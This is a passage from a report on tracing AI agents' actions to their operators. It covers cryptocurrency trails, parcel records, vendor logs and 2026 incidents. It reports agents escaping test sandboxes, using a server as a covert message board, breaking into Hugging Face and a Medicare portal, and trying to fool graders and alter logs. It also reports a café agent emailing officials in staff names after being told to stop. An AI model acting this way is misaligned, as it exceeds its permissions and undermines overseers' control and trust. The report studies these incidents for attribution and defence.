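| Still traceable | 68.57% | $960 million |
| No longer traceable | 27.59% | $386 million |
| Frozen | 3.84% | $54 million |

Investigators could therefore trace most of the money, but Bybit still couldn't get it back. Even the frozen share hadn't necessarily been returned, since freezing money only stops it from moving. Zhou said that much of the untraceable share had passed through mixers. These are one company's figures from early in the case, and later seizures or further laundering would change them.

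Meiklejohn and colleagues argued in 2013 that Bitcoin was unattractive for laundering large sums, because thieves would eventually have to use an exchange that could identify them. The Bybit theft supports their point about tracing but weakens their conclusion, because the risk of being identified deters a group that works for a government and can wait much less than it deters a thief who fears arrest or needs an account in their own name.

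No tracing company will work urgently to find an operator who pays an agent's $40 server bill in cryptocurrency, and a new wallet has no earlier thefts linked to it. But if the operator bought the coins at an exchange under their own name, an investigator may need only one subpoena to identify them.

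## What records does a physical delivery leave?

Several companies handle a parcel between the shop and the door, and each records where it is going. A device ordered by an AI agent is usually easier to trace than a rented server, because it has to reach a real address, where somebody usually collects it. Tracing is hardest when the parcel goes to a forwarding company or a hired helper, who may be the only link to the final recipient.

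### From the order to the door

Suppose the agent in the running example orders the device from a shop in Germany for delivery to Chicago. The shop creates an order under the buyer's account, and the card issuer records the payment and can name the cardholder. The shop hands the parcel to a carrier with a waybill, a document identifying the sender, recipient and parcel. The carrier scans the parcel number at each depot, someone declares the contents to customs, and the driver records the delivery.

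| Record | Who holds it | What it normally contains | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order | Shop | Buyer's account, item and delivery address | The shop decides, but tax rules usually preserve the invoice for years |
| Waybill | Shop and carrier | Names and addresses of sender and recipient, often a phone number | One year for the equivalent document in US road freight; otherwise it depends on the carrier |
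| Scans | Carrier | Time and place of each scan | 120 days for ordinary US Postal Service tracking, unless the sender pays for longer |
| Customs declaration | Importer, customs broker and customs agency | Sender, recipient, contents, value and country of origin | Importers and brokers must keep their records for five years in the United States and at least three in the EU |
| Proof of delivery | Carrier | Time and place, sometimes with a signature or photograph | Up to two years for US Postal Service products that require a signature |

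If the parcel arrives on 12 March and the investigator asks about it on 1 August, 142 days later, the Postal Service's ordinary tracking history may be gone. The order and the customs declaration still contain the address, so losing the tracking history matters less than losing a cloud provider's only log of who created a server. But those documents show only where the shop meant to send the parcel, not whether it arrived.

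A sale within one country leaves no customs record. For parcels posted from abroad, the 2018 STOP Act requires the US Postal Service to obtain electronic details of the sender, recipient and contents before the parcels arrive. Nobody normally checks the names against an identity document, so a false name can appear on the order, the waybill and the customs declaration.

### Why goods narrow anonymity

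A device can be in only one place at a time, while a program can copy a file to another country in seconds without anyone there to receive it. A package may still arrive if the name on the label is false, but it usually won't if the address is false.

An investigator can visit the address, ask who rents it and look for camera footage. If the police learn of the parcel before it arrives, they can let the carrier deliver it and watch who picks it up. The shop may also have recorded the device's serial number, and the manufacturer may know when someone first registered it.

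An address doesn't always identify one person. A receptionist may sign for everyone in a building, and a driver may leave a parcel in a doorway where anyone can take it. The recipient may have nothing to do with the order, since an agent can send goods to a stranger by mistake or to harass them.

### Extra checks on sensitive goods

US export rules require a licence to sell certain goods to listed companies and people. They also restrict some uses, such as weapons programmes, whoever the buyer is. Exporters risk penalties for a forbidden sale, so they check buyers and end users (whoever will finally use the goods) against government lists, though the rules don't prescribe one screening procedure. The Commerce Department advises them to watch for warning signs, such as a customer with little business background or a freight forwarder named as the final destination. Exporters must keep their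 records for five years. The EU has similar rules for goods with both civilian and military uses.

Some chemicals require checks on the buyer even when they don't cross a border. US sellers of chemicals that can be used to make illegal drugs must identify the buyer in each regulated transaction and keep a record for two years. Since February 2021, EU law has barred most members of the public from buying the more dangerous ingredients for explosives. Sellers must check a business buyer's identity and trade, keep the details for 18 months and report suspicious transactions within 24 hours.

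The law on synthetic DNA is much less settled. Companies that make DNA to order can check who the customer is and whether the sequence comes from a dangerous organism. In the United States, these checks began as voluntary guidance in 2010, according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). The White House science office, OSTP, tried to make them more binding with its *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024). Researchers with federal life-science funding would have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from suppliers that followed the framework. According to *White House publishes framework for Nucleic Acid Screening*, those suppliers had to screen customers and sequences, report suspicious orders to the FBI and keep records of orders.

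In May 2025, President Trump ordered the framework revised or replaced within 90 days, by early August. The US health department's preparedness office, ASPR, promises an update once the new version is available, in a notice titled *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. As of July 2026, the Congressional Research Service could not establish that a new version existed, according to Legis1, which reports on Congress.

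Even the 2024 framework would not have covered a private buyer with no federal money. In *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025), the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation asked Congress for clear authority to regulate such sales. In an open letter of June 2026, researchers, security experts and former White House officials called for mandatory screening and record-keeping (covered in GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping*, 2026). The European Commission proposed mandatory checks in December 2025 as part of a Biotech Act. For now, whether an investigator can find the buyer of a DNA order in the United States may depend on what information the seller chose to request and keep.

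All these checks, like a cloud host's identity checks, concern the customer and don't show whether an agent placed the order. Comparing a name with a list also can't show that the buyer gave the right name. The checks are more useful for tracing when the seller must confirm that the business exists and that the delivery address belongs to it.

### Agents that bought real goods

Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, has put several of them in charge of real shops. The first, Claudius, used the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 and ran a small fridge of snacks in Anthropic's San Francisco office in 2025. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how Claudius found suppliers of Dutch chocolate milk and stocked tungsten cubes. But its email tool couldn't send real messages. Andon Labs posed as the wholesaler without telling the agent, and its employees restocked the fridge. Any outside shop that sold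 the goods would have dealt with Andon Labs and had no sign that a model had chosen them.

A carrier's scan is better evidence of a delivery than an agent's statements, because somebody had to handle the parcel to create the scan. The statements of one agent, Claudius, would have misled an investigator. It claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the home of the cartoon family the Simpsons, to sign a contract, and it promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

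Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) reports that the project had grown to seven machines with more than $14,000 in total sales by August 2025. A follow-up, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), reports that Claudius gained a web browser to check prices and delivery times. Anthropic still withheld a payment interface so that the agent had to check with a person before buying anything, and people delivered the goods and stacked the shelves. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed messaging the thieves to demand payment, though it had no way of finding out who they were. Delivery records would not identify the thieves, because those records could only show how the goods reached the fridge.

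Later agents could spend money more directly. *When an AI Agent Opens a New Store* says that Andon's founders signed a three-year lease for a shop in San Francisco, put $100,000 in a bank account and gave a debit card to an agent called Luna. Luna stocked candles, card games and books about mushrooms. It also made some large unnecessary orders, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. It hired two people to work in the shop, but Andon Labs formally employs them (Fortune, 2026).

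An investigator could quite easily trace Luna's card or the shop's lease to Andon Labs. It would be harder to establish whether Luna or a person chose a particular item. Andon Market's *On Running a Real Business*, a post in Luna's name, responds to a request for logs that separate human decisions from the agent's. It describes Luna approving orders for tinned seafood and greeting cards, and consulting its human "Board" when it hits a constraint. That description is not a log, and a supplier's invoice for the seafood wouldn't show who chose it either.

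Andon Labs put an agent called Mona in charge of a café in Stockholm. Mona ran on Google's Gemini, according to PBS's *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (2026), whereas Luna used Anthropic's Claude. Investigators would have to ask a different model vendor about each business, even though Andon Labs ran both. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* reports that Mona ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen without a stove and placed ten orders with one supplier in 48 hours. The baristas displayed Mona's stranger purchases, including 6,000 napkins, on a "Hall of Shame" shelf.

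Mona also emailed the city's alcohol licensing department in an employee's name, apparently because it expected officials to answer a person faster. After being told to stop, it did the same in another colleague's name. *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm* (Willison, 2026) quotes Andon's account of Mona getting an outdoor seating permit through a police website that didn't require BankID, Sweden's electronic identity system. The name on an email or form may therefore belong to someone who never saw it. But a seating permit covers a particular stretch of pavement, so the police would at least know which café it was for.

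Willison thinks it is unethical to let such agents take up outsiders' time, and wants a person to approve any action that affects those outsiders. If the operator recorded each approval, the records would also help an investigator work out who was responsible for an order.

These experiments are good evidence that agents can choose and order goods with little help. They are poor evidence of how easily investigators could find a hidden operator, because nobody had to trace Andon Labs, which signed the leases, employed the staff and published what happened. An operator who wanted to hide would have avoided many of those steps, but would have found it harder to do without someone to receive the goods.

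### Forwarding companies and hired people

A forwarding company receives parcels at its own address and sends them on to its customers. Most customers have ordinary reasons for using one, such as buying from a shop that doesn't deliver to their country. The shop's records and the first carrier's scans end at the forwarder's warehouse, so an investigator has to ask the forwarder for the customer's name and the next address.

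In the United States, a business that receives mail on behalf of customers must have each customer fill in a Postal Service form and show two kinds of identification. Other countries have different rules. If a forwarder keeps poor records, or works in a country that won't cooperate, an investigator faces much the same problem as with a careless reseller of servers.

An agent can also hire somebody to do physical work. Andon Labs had an office agent called Bengt with an email account, a phone number and no spending limit, though the company's founders say in Latent Space's *Reality* that they monitored it closely. Their post *Towards a happy future with AI employers* describes how Bengt hired a man named Vadim online to assemble a gym. Bengt phoned him with instructions, watched him through a camera and paid him. It didn't disclose that it was an AI, but Vadim had guessed from its voice. Vadim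 could have given an investigator the number that called him, details of the payment and the place where he worked.

RentAHuman is a website where AI agents can hire people for physical tasks. The Decoder, which suspects the site is a joke, reports in *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans to do the real-world* that people list their skills and locations, and agents search the listings, assign tasks and pay in stablecoins. Built In's *At RentAHuman, AI Is the Boss and Humans Are 'Meatworkers'* includes deliveries among the tasks. The site has claimed more than 70,000 registered people, but Landes's *Rent-a-Human* reports that researchers found only 83 visible profiles. A $40 job to collect a parcel from a post office attracted 30 applicants but remained incomplete. This suggests that people may be willing to collect parcels for agents, but it doesn't show that many do so.

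If somebody takes such a job, the carrier's record may contain the worker's name instead of the operator's. The worker can describe the instructions and say where the parcel went next, but may know the client only by an account name. The site may have the messages and the wallet address the payment came from. An investigator can try to trace that address through the public ledger.

If the worker gave the parcel to a stranger and nobody recorded the handover, the delivery trail may end there. An investigator can still trace the payment for the order or, if the device later connects to its manufacturer's service, look for its serial number there.

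## How were AI agents identified in the incidents of 2026, and how long did it take?

In most of the incidents that became public in 2026, the company running the AI agents identified them from its own records. OpenAI connected its agents with the intrusion at Hugging Face nine days after the intrusion began. OpenAI took 83 days to tell the Australian government that one of its agents had broken into a Medicare website. Nobody has publicly named the operator of MJ Rathbun, the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh in February. Almost all the cases in which agents were identified come from companies that had detailed logs and chose to disclose what they found, so these cases are a poor guide to how often agents go unidentified.

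### What Hugging Face could tell from its logs

Hugging Face detected the intrusion in the week of 13 July 2026 and announced it on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported that a system of autonomous AI agents had carried out the whole attack, reaching some internal datasets and taking several credentials. Hugging Face also notified law enforcement.

Hugging Face had an unusually good record of what the agents did, with more than 17,000 logged events. It used AI models to put the events in order, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from decoys, which took hours instead of the usual days. The first models it tried refused to process the attack commands because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) identifies these models as Anthropic's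 Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that it could run on its own machines.

Hugging Face couldn't tell from this who was responsible. It didn't know which model the agents were using, and guessed that it was either a hosted model whose safeguards somebody had bypassed or an open-weight model that had none. Both guesses suggested an outside attacker. In fact, the agents ran mainly on a research model that only a few OpenAI employees used and that OpenAI was testing without the usual safeguards.

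The log didn't lead straight to OpenAI, because the agents had worked through other people's accounts and machines. They used credentials that customers of Hugging Face and other services had exposed online, and they passed instructions through ordinary public websites. They also took over a program that a customer of the cloud company Modal had left open to anyone, and used it as a base. An investigator who followed the connection back to Modal would have found the name of a customer who had nothing to do with the attack.

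skybrian, in *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a later and fuller reconstruction by Hugging Face. It covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, although the agents spent only about two and a half days inside the company's systems. The extra time probably comes from logs that the agents had left on a code sandbox, an isolated environment for running programs.

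### The earlier warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI was using a test called ExploitGym to measure how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. The agents taking the test were not supposed to have internet access. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the agents reached the internet through Artifactory, a server that supplied them with software packages, and looked for the answers there. They had also used the server as a message board to share credentials and advice with one another.

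OpenAI had received several warnings about this before it learned that its agents had entered Hugging Face.

| Date in 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | | An alert leads staff to the test and the message board. They let the test continue |
| 5 July | | After an outage, staff find an unauthorised user account on the server and take the server offline |
| 7 July | | Resumes its cybersecurity tests on a rebuilt server |
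| 11–13 July | Agents are inside its systems | |
| 16 July | Announces the intrusion without knowing who is responsible | |
| 17 July | | Asks Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the intrusion affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | | Another alert leads staff to the same test, and they begin to stop it |
| 20 July | Confirms that its evidence matches OpenAI's | Finds Hugging Face credentials and contacts the company |
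| 21 July | | Announces that its models were responsible |

The alerts of 27 June and 5 July came before the agents entered Hugging Face, so they couldn't have revealed that intrusion, but they gave OpenAI evidence that agents in this test were breaking out of their limits. An internal team had seen signs of this earlier, around 26 May, when it observed an agent using the message board and found cases of forbidden internet access.

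When Hugging Face announced an attack by unknown agents, OpenAI already had records of its own agents misbehaving. But in early July, the leaders responsible for incident response either didn't know about the message board or didn't understand how much it mattered. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether OpenAI was one of the victims.

OpenAI accepts that some early signals could have triggered a faster response. It also says its current system for monitoring agents' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the intrusion. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the claim after it had studied the incident and knew what to look for.

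### How the two companies matched their records

On 19 July, OpenAI's security software flagged unusual requests on the company's research servers. Staff traced them to ExploitGym and began stopping the test about five and a half hours after the alert. The alert eventually led to the match with the Hugging Face intrusion, but at that point staff had no reason to connect the test with it. OpenAI says the attacks on its own systems played no part in that intrusion.

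While examining an earlier run of the test, staff found that agents had stored files in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls Organization 1. The account belonged to an ordinary user whose credential had leaked online. OpenAI preserved the files and found Hugging Face credentials among them. On 20 July it contacted Hugging Face so the company could cancel the credentials.

Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of these credentials while responding to the intrusion into its own systems. As Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI discovered its responsibility while trying to warn the victim. Hugging Face then reported two more matches. Its investigators had also found the same storage account and the hostname, or network name, of OpenAI's Artifactory server.

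The credentials were the weakest of the three pieces of evidence, because two unrelated intruders can obtain the same credential. OpenAI says only that the credentials made it "possible" that both companies were investigating one incident. The storage account was stronger evidence, because each company had reached it by a separate route. The hostname pointed most directly to OpenAI. An attacker could in theory leave another company's hostname to mislead investigators, but OpenAI could check this one against its own logs.

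All three were exact identifiers that one company could read out and the other could look up, so nobody had to recognise a model from its style or behaviour. Comparing the companies' general descriptions might have failed. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* points out that the companies' first public accounts differed on how the agents had got in. Someone who read only those accounts could have taken them for two separate attacks.

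The intrusion went untraced between 16 and 20 July, although it was traceable. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* describes Hugging Face's disclosure as the victim's view and says OpenAI later supplied what Hugging Face couldn't. On 20 July, Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) still described the attacker only as an AI agent framework. By the end of that day, the two companies had made the connection by talking to each other.

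OpenAI might easily have missed what its agents had done. If its staff had deleted the agents' files from the storage account, they would have destroyed the credentials that prompted the call to Hugging Face. If Hugging Face had simply thanked OpenAI for the warning and said it had dealt with the problem, OpenAI might have taken longer to find out.

Finding the company behind the intrusion took nine days, but the public had no outside account of the agents' individual roles until 46 days after the intrusion began. OpenAI's first announcement named GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, but its president, Greg Brockman, told Fortune that these were only the two models the company had mentioned. OpenAI's technical report later attributed most of the intrusion to the unreleased model and a few specific actions to GPT-5.6 agents. METR, a research organisation that OpenAI brought in,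 reported on 26 August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack.

### The Medicare portal

Services Australia, the agency that administers Medicare, learned from OpenAI that one of the company's AI agents had broken into a statistics website the agency runs. OpenAI had asked the agent to research public spending on medicines as part of an internal test. The agent broke into the site after failing to get non-public data from another Australian government body, and reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

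Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government released in November. In Australian time, the delays were as follows:

- The agent entered the website on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, 54 days later.
- OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, after another 29 days.
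- The agency's staff first saw the email almost 36 hours later, during a daily check of an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public.
- They confirmed on 15 September that the website had the flaw OpenAI described, and took it offline that evening.
- The prime minister's office learned of the incident on 19 September.

The government received its first notice 83 days after the break-in. Some reports date the break-in to 18 June because that was still the date in the United States when it happened. Counting from 18 June to the Australian date of the email gives 84 days, but this mixes two time zones.

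OpenAI found the break-in at the Medicare web portal during a retrospective review of billions of test and training runs. It had begun looking for misaligned activity (behaviour its developers didn't intend) after the Hugging Face case, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. If Hugging Face hadn't noticed its own intruder, OpenAI might not have searched its records so thoroughly, and the Australian government might never have heard about the break-in.

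Identifying the agent took no extra time, because OpenAI had discovered the break-in through its own agent's records. The long delays occurred because OpenAI didn't look earlier and didn't tell the government sooner. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that OpenAI said it spent the weeks between discovery and notification "validating and investigating the facts". OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later told a parliamentary committee that the company's response hadn't been good enough.

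According to the email, the agent had listed files, read parts of the website's internal programs and settings, and created a small test file on the server. Services Australia could check these details, and on 18 September its security team was still comparing its logs with OpenAI's description. When the prime minister announced the incident on 24 September, investigators were also trying to find out which other government systems the agent had affected, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026).

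The agent had visited three other Australian government websites. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles said at the time that these visits appeared entirely normal and that the agent had seen only public information. An agency has little reason to investigate such a visit, because an agent downloading a public table leaves much the same log entry as a person would.

OpenAI reported a later case in New South Wales much faster. Kwon said that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, with an alarm that goes off if they use the internet unexpectedly. This allowed the company to tell the state government about the unauthorised access within 48 hours, according to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026). The figure comes from OpenAI and concerns a single case, but it suggests that much of the delay in the Medicare case was avoidable, since OpenAI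 needed only to notice what its agent was doing.

### Tests run by Anthropic and Google

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three real organisations during security tests it had set up incorrectly. One model had also published a malicious software package, which ran on 15 systems. The tests went back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), so at least 91 days passed between the earliest test and the disclosure.

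Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, told the Australian committee that after the Hugging Face intrusion the company had searched hundreds of millions of conversation records and found no similar cases involving Australian websites. That is useful evidence about Anthropic's own models, but the search could have missed incidents, and outsiders can't easily repeat it.

There is less evidence about Google. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a Ukrainian news report, says that Google's Gemini model got into the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test in May 2026. It calls this the first known case of a model leaving a controlled test and entering real systems, although Anthropic's earliest breaches were in April. JawaPos' *Albanese Ungkap Agen AI OpenAI Akses Portal Medicare Australia Tanpa Izin* (2026), citing Reuters, says that Google, Anthropic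 and Meta had all disclosed by 24 September that their agents had accessed outside systems.

About four months passed between Google's test and the reports in late September. Google may have known almost immediately that the model was its own, and may have told the three companies privately long before the public found out, so four months is not necessarily how long identification took. The same is true of Anthropic's 91 days.

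### Two cases with outside operators

In every case so far, the company that made the model also ran the agents. It could search its own logs without asking anyone else, and it knew who was responsible once it recognised the activity. Outside operators run most agents, so someone also has to link the operator's account with the vendor to a person or organisation.

In 2025, a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to spy on about 30 organisations. Anthropic noticed suspicious activity in mid-September, spent about ten days working out its extent, and banned accounts as it found them. In November it announced that it had "high confidence" that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

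Anthropic could see the instructions the group gave its agents and the accounts that sent them. But it publicly identified only a type of sponsor and named no individual, and it published too little technical evidence for outsiders to check its conclusion properly. Nobody publicly attributed the Mexican case described earlier, even to a group.

The MJ Rathbun case ended without anyone naming the agent's operator, although Shambaugh knew from the start which GitHub account the attack came from. The agent's records were spread across several model vendors, and none of them is known to have searched its logs.

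The difference in effort put into investigating probably mattered as much as the difference in records. A vendor has a strong reason to investigate an espionage campaign. An insulting blog post can hurt its subject, but it is unlikely to lead several companies to search their logs or a prosecutor to demand them.

### Comparing the delays

| Incident | Action | Discovery | Attribution | Days elapsed | Deciding evidence |
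|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July 2026 | Hugging Face, week of 13 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face, 20 July | 9 from the start of the intrusion | Matching credentials, storage account and hostname |
| Medicare website | 19 June 2026 | OpenAI, by 12 August | Immediate once OpenAI found it; government told on 10 September | 54 to discovery, 83 to notification | OpenAI's records of its own agents |
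| Anthropic's tests | From April 2026 | Anthropic, date unclear | Public on 30 July | At least 91 from the earliest test to disclosure | Anthropic's own account |
| Google's test | May 2026 | Date unclear | Public by 24 September | About four months from test to late-September reports | Google's own account |
| GTG-1002 | September 2025 or earlier | Anthropic, mid-September | Public in November; no individual named | About 60 from discovery to publication | Activity on accounts at the model vendor |
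| MJ Rathbun | February 2026 | Shambaugh, at once | Operator came forward anonymously after about a week | No public name | The operator's own message |

The figures for days elapsed measure different things, so averaging them would be misleading. In the Hugging Face case, the nine days include a search for the responsible party, because the victim found the intrusion before learning who was behind it. In the Medicare case, almost all the time passed before anyone at OpenAI noticed the incident or while the company prepared to report it. The figures for Anthropic and Google count the days until the public found out, which may have been long after the companies did.

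The Hugging Face case is the only one in which two organisations combined separate records to identify an unknown operator. This took four days from the public disclosure, which is fast for an investigation of this kind. But the operator was a large company that was already investigating its own agents and wanted to help, whereas an operator who feared prosecution would have had no reason to telephone the victim.

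### Whether the records would still exist

The Hugging Face match took nine days, which is within most of the default retention periods described earlier. The main exception would be records such as Microsoft's free-tier sign-in logs, which last seven days. The Medicare notification came much closer to the limit for other logs. If the website had used AWS or Azure with default settings, the management records from 19 June would have expired on 17 September, a week after OpenAI's email. Services Australia's staff were still checking logs the next day.

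That is only an illustration, because the website was an old system that may have kept different logs, and management records wouldn't necessarily have captured what the agent did there. Still, an ordinary business might have little time to act after such a late warning. If it kept logs for 30 days, it would have lost the relevant entries on 19 July, more than three weeks before OpenAI found the incident.

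Logs from the earliest of Anthropic's tests would have passed the 90-day limit before the public disclosure. If Anthropic had already told the affected organisations, they could have saved their logs in time. A victim that first learned of a breach from the news might have had no logs left to compare with Anthropic's account.

OpenAI's records began well before the Hugging Face intrusion. Its technical report traces the agents' activity on Artifactory to a file that one of them wrote on 20 April, three months before the companies made the match. But these were records of OpenAI's own tests. A vendor may keep its customers' conversations for a much shorter time, so a victim can't assume that the records will still exist when it asks for them.

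When two companies hold parts of the evidence, a trace can fail if either part disappears. Suppose a victim keeps its logs for 30 days and a model vendor keeps its own for a year. If the victim learns of the incident after 60 days, the vendor may be able to describe exactly what the agent tried to do, but the victim may be unable to check independently whether it succeeded. OpenAI's evidence that the agent hadn't reached patients' records was more useful to the Australian government because Services Australia still had its own logs to examine.

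### Cases that nobody identified

The public cases are a biased sample because an incident usually becomes public only after someone has identified the agent. AI companies are especially likely to appear among them because they can search enormous numbers of their own records. Until new laws take effect, these companies can also largely choose what to report. OpenAI and Anthropic both told the Australian parliament that they could currently decide whether to notify victims, according to The Standard's *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

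Leaving out unidentified agents also makes tracing look faster than it is. In an invented example, investigators study ten incidents and identify the agents in four of them, after 2, 9, 83 and 110 days, an average of 51 days. The other six remain unsolved after 200 days. Even if investigators solved all six the next day, the average for the ten would be more than 140 days. If they never solved them, there would be no meaningful average for the ten.

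Nobody knows how many unsolved cases there are. According to FBC News' *Government’s AI hack reveal all in the timing*, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said after the Medicare announcement that agents had wrongly accessed information in dozens of cases, and reports described intrusions at US university and government websites. Even a complete list of these cases would include only those that someone had noticed and attributed to an agent. A website owner who finds signs of a break-in may record it as the work of an unknown hacker.

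Some suspected cases, such as the RubyGems attack described earlier, also remain unresolved. It is too early to count that attack as a successful trace, but a fair sample should include difficult cases like it.

The agents in the company tests may also have been easier to identify than agents whose operators want to hide. OpenAI's agents wrote openly in their reasoning about deceiving the test's automatic grader. Some tried to alter their outputs or message logs, but OpenAI says the attempts it observed didn't affect the logs its graders and monitors used. It found little evidence that the agents were trying to fool human reviewers. A person who sends an agent to attack someone is unlikely to keep a complete record of the agent's reasoning and search it to help the victim.

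Some of these delays may be shorter in future. OpenAI wasn't watching its tests closely enough in June, and the New South Wales case suggests that live monitoring can cut the delay from months to days. The Australian government has accepted recommendations for mandatory reporting by AI companies and plans to include them in legislation in 2027. Such a law could reveal incidents that companies would otherwise not disclose, but it would reveal much less about self-hosted agents, because no AI company would have their logs.

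## Can an observed action be linked to the model account behind it?

A victim usually can't link an action to a model account without the model vendor's help, and the vendor needs something specific to search for. Behaviour can suggest that an AI agent was involved, but not whose agent it was. One proposal is to plant canaries, described earlier, for the vendor to find in its logs. In tests, this worked well when operators didn't try to evade it and less reliably when they did. It doesn't work if the vendor has deleted the logs or the agent doesn't use a vendor.

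### Signs that an agent acted

On 3 December 2026, AWS presented findings from MadPot, its network of decoy servers, according to Clubic's *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (2026). One decoy posed as an MCP server, which offers tools for agents to use. A visitor asked for the list of tools and, within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, correctly used the tool that gave out fake cloud credentials.

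The visitor tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error, according to Computertrends' *Útoky na AI systémy rostou nejrychleji, útočníci nasazují autonomní agenty* (2026). About a quarter of the actions came less than half a second after the previous one. The longest pauses, of 30 to 68 seconds, came when the visitor changed strategy. It tried five ways of copying data out of the decoy.

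AWS concluded with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. It reasoned that a person would have needed hours to understand the unfamiliar tools and would probably have made a typing error. A fixed script could have worked as fast but couldn't have used tools it wasn't written for. The argument is sensible but doesn't rule out a person who chose the target and stepped in occasionally while a model did the rest. It would also help to know how often people and scripts produce a similar pattern by chance. MadPot records about two billion interactions a day, according to Infobae's *AWS advierte que ataques contra sistemas de IA crecieron 800%* (2026), so even rare coincidences could occur.

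Agents are easier to spot on a decoy than on a busy website, because a decoy has no ordinary users. Speed is an unreliable sign of an agent. IBTimes UK's *Root Access in 11 Minutes* describes a September 2026 attack on East Asian universities by agents running on Cairn, an open-source tool for testing security. The agents took about 16 hours to carry out 148 actions against one database, or about one every six and a half minutes, which a person could easily match.

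Very fast traffic may come from an ordinary scanning program. In November 2026, an attacker sent the AI company Perplexity about 48,000 requests in 13 minutes, according to Help Net Security's *AI agent that failed to breach Perplexity compromised two other companies* (2026). The volume showed that the attack was automated, but the best evidence that an agent was behind it came from files the attacker had left exposed on its server. They showed that the attack ran on Cairn and that, in one campaign, a single worker agent had created 276 follow-up tasks over 19.5 hours. The agent had marked 37 lines of attack as dead ends, and later tasks returned to 19 of them with something new.

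The name a program gives is even weaker evidence. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, security researcher hrbrmstr (2026) describes putting fake AWS credentials on decoy servers. Over six days, someone using six Google Cloud machines took 53 of the credentials and tried them on Amazon Bedrock, a service for calling AI models. The script used dozens or hundreds of names in each run, including those of OpenAI's and Anthropic's web crawlers. The machines' internet addresses were more useful, because Google can look up which customer was using each machine.

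### What an agent's own records reveal

Investigators sometimes learn more when an agent mistakenly sends them its records. Cybernews' *AI agents stole API keys to bankroll a month of autonomous cybercrime* describes a campaign that began on 3 October 2026, in which agents stole API keys, which are codes that let a program call a service and charge the calls to an account. Some of the agents then sent requests to MadPot decoys that posed as services for reaching AI models. The requests contained the agents' working memory, including descriptions of their campaigns and targets.

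AWS linked the campaigns to several Chinese groups with moderate confidence, based on instructions in simplified Chinese, time-zone settings, the choice of targets and the tools used. It attributed the university attacks in much the same way, after finding an exposed Cairn server. Clues like these can point to a country or a type of group, but they don't identify anyone, and another attacker could imitate them.

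The decoys received roughly what a model vendor receives every time an agent calls it. A real vendor also knows which account to charge.

### What model vendors log and for how long

A vendor's log can contain much of an agent's history. The program that runs an agent often resends earlier steps, including tool results, with each call to give the model context for the next step. A single log entry may therefore include the operator's instructions, several web pages and the error messages the agent received.

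Vendors delete much of this quite soon. The table shows how long they usually keep text that developers send through an API (the interface for calling a model from a program), under their terms at the end of 2025.

| Service | Usual retention of inputs and outputs |
|---|---|
| OpenAI API | Up to 30 days, to check for abuse |
| Anthropic API | 7 days, down from 30 before September 2025 |
| Google Gemini API | 55 days, to check for abuse |
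| Amazon Bedrock | Not stored by default; the customer can switch logging on |

Some records are kept for longer than usual, and others for less time. Anthropic could keep text it had flagged as breaking its rules for up to two years. Consumer chat services often keep conversations until the user deletes them. But Anthropic might delete records of an operator's ordinary API calls within a week, well before many victims notice anything has happened.

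Some business customers have zero-retention contracts, under which the vendor doesn't normally store text after processing it. Hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The vendor still needs billing records, which may show when an account made calls and how much text it sent. An investigator could compare those times with the agent's actions, but couldn't search for words the agent had read.

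A court can make a vendor keep data it would otherwise delete. In May 2025, a US judge hearing the New York Times's copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve output logs, and the general duty to preserve them lasted until September. OpenAI said the order didn't affect customers with zero-retention contracts, since it had nothing of theirs to preserve.

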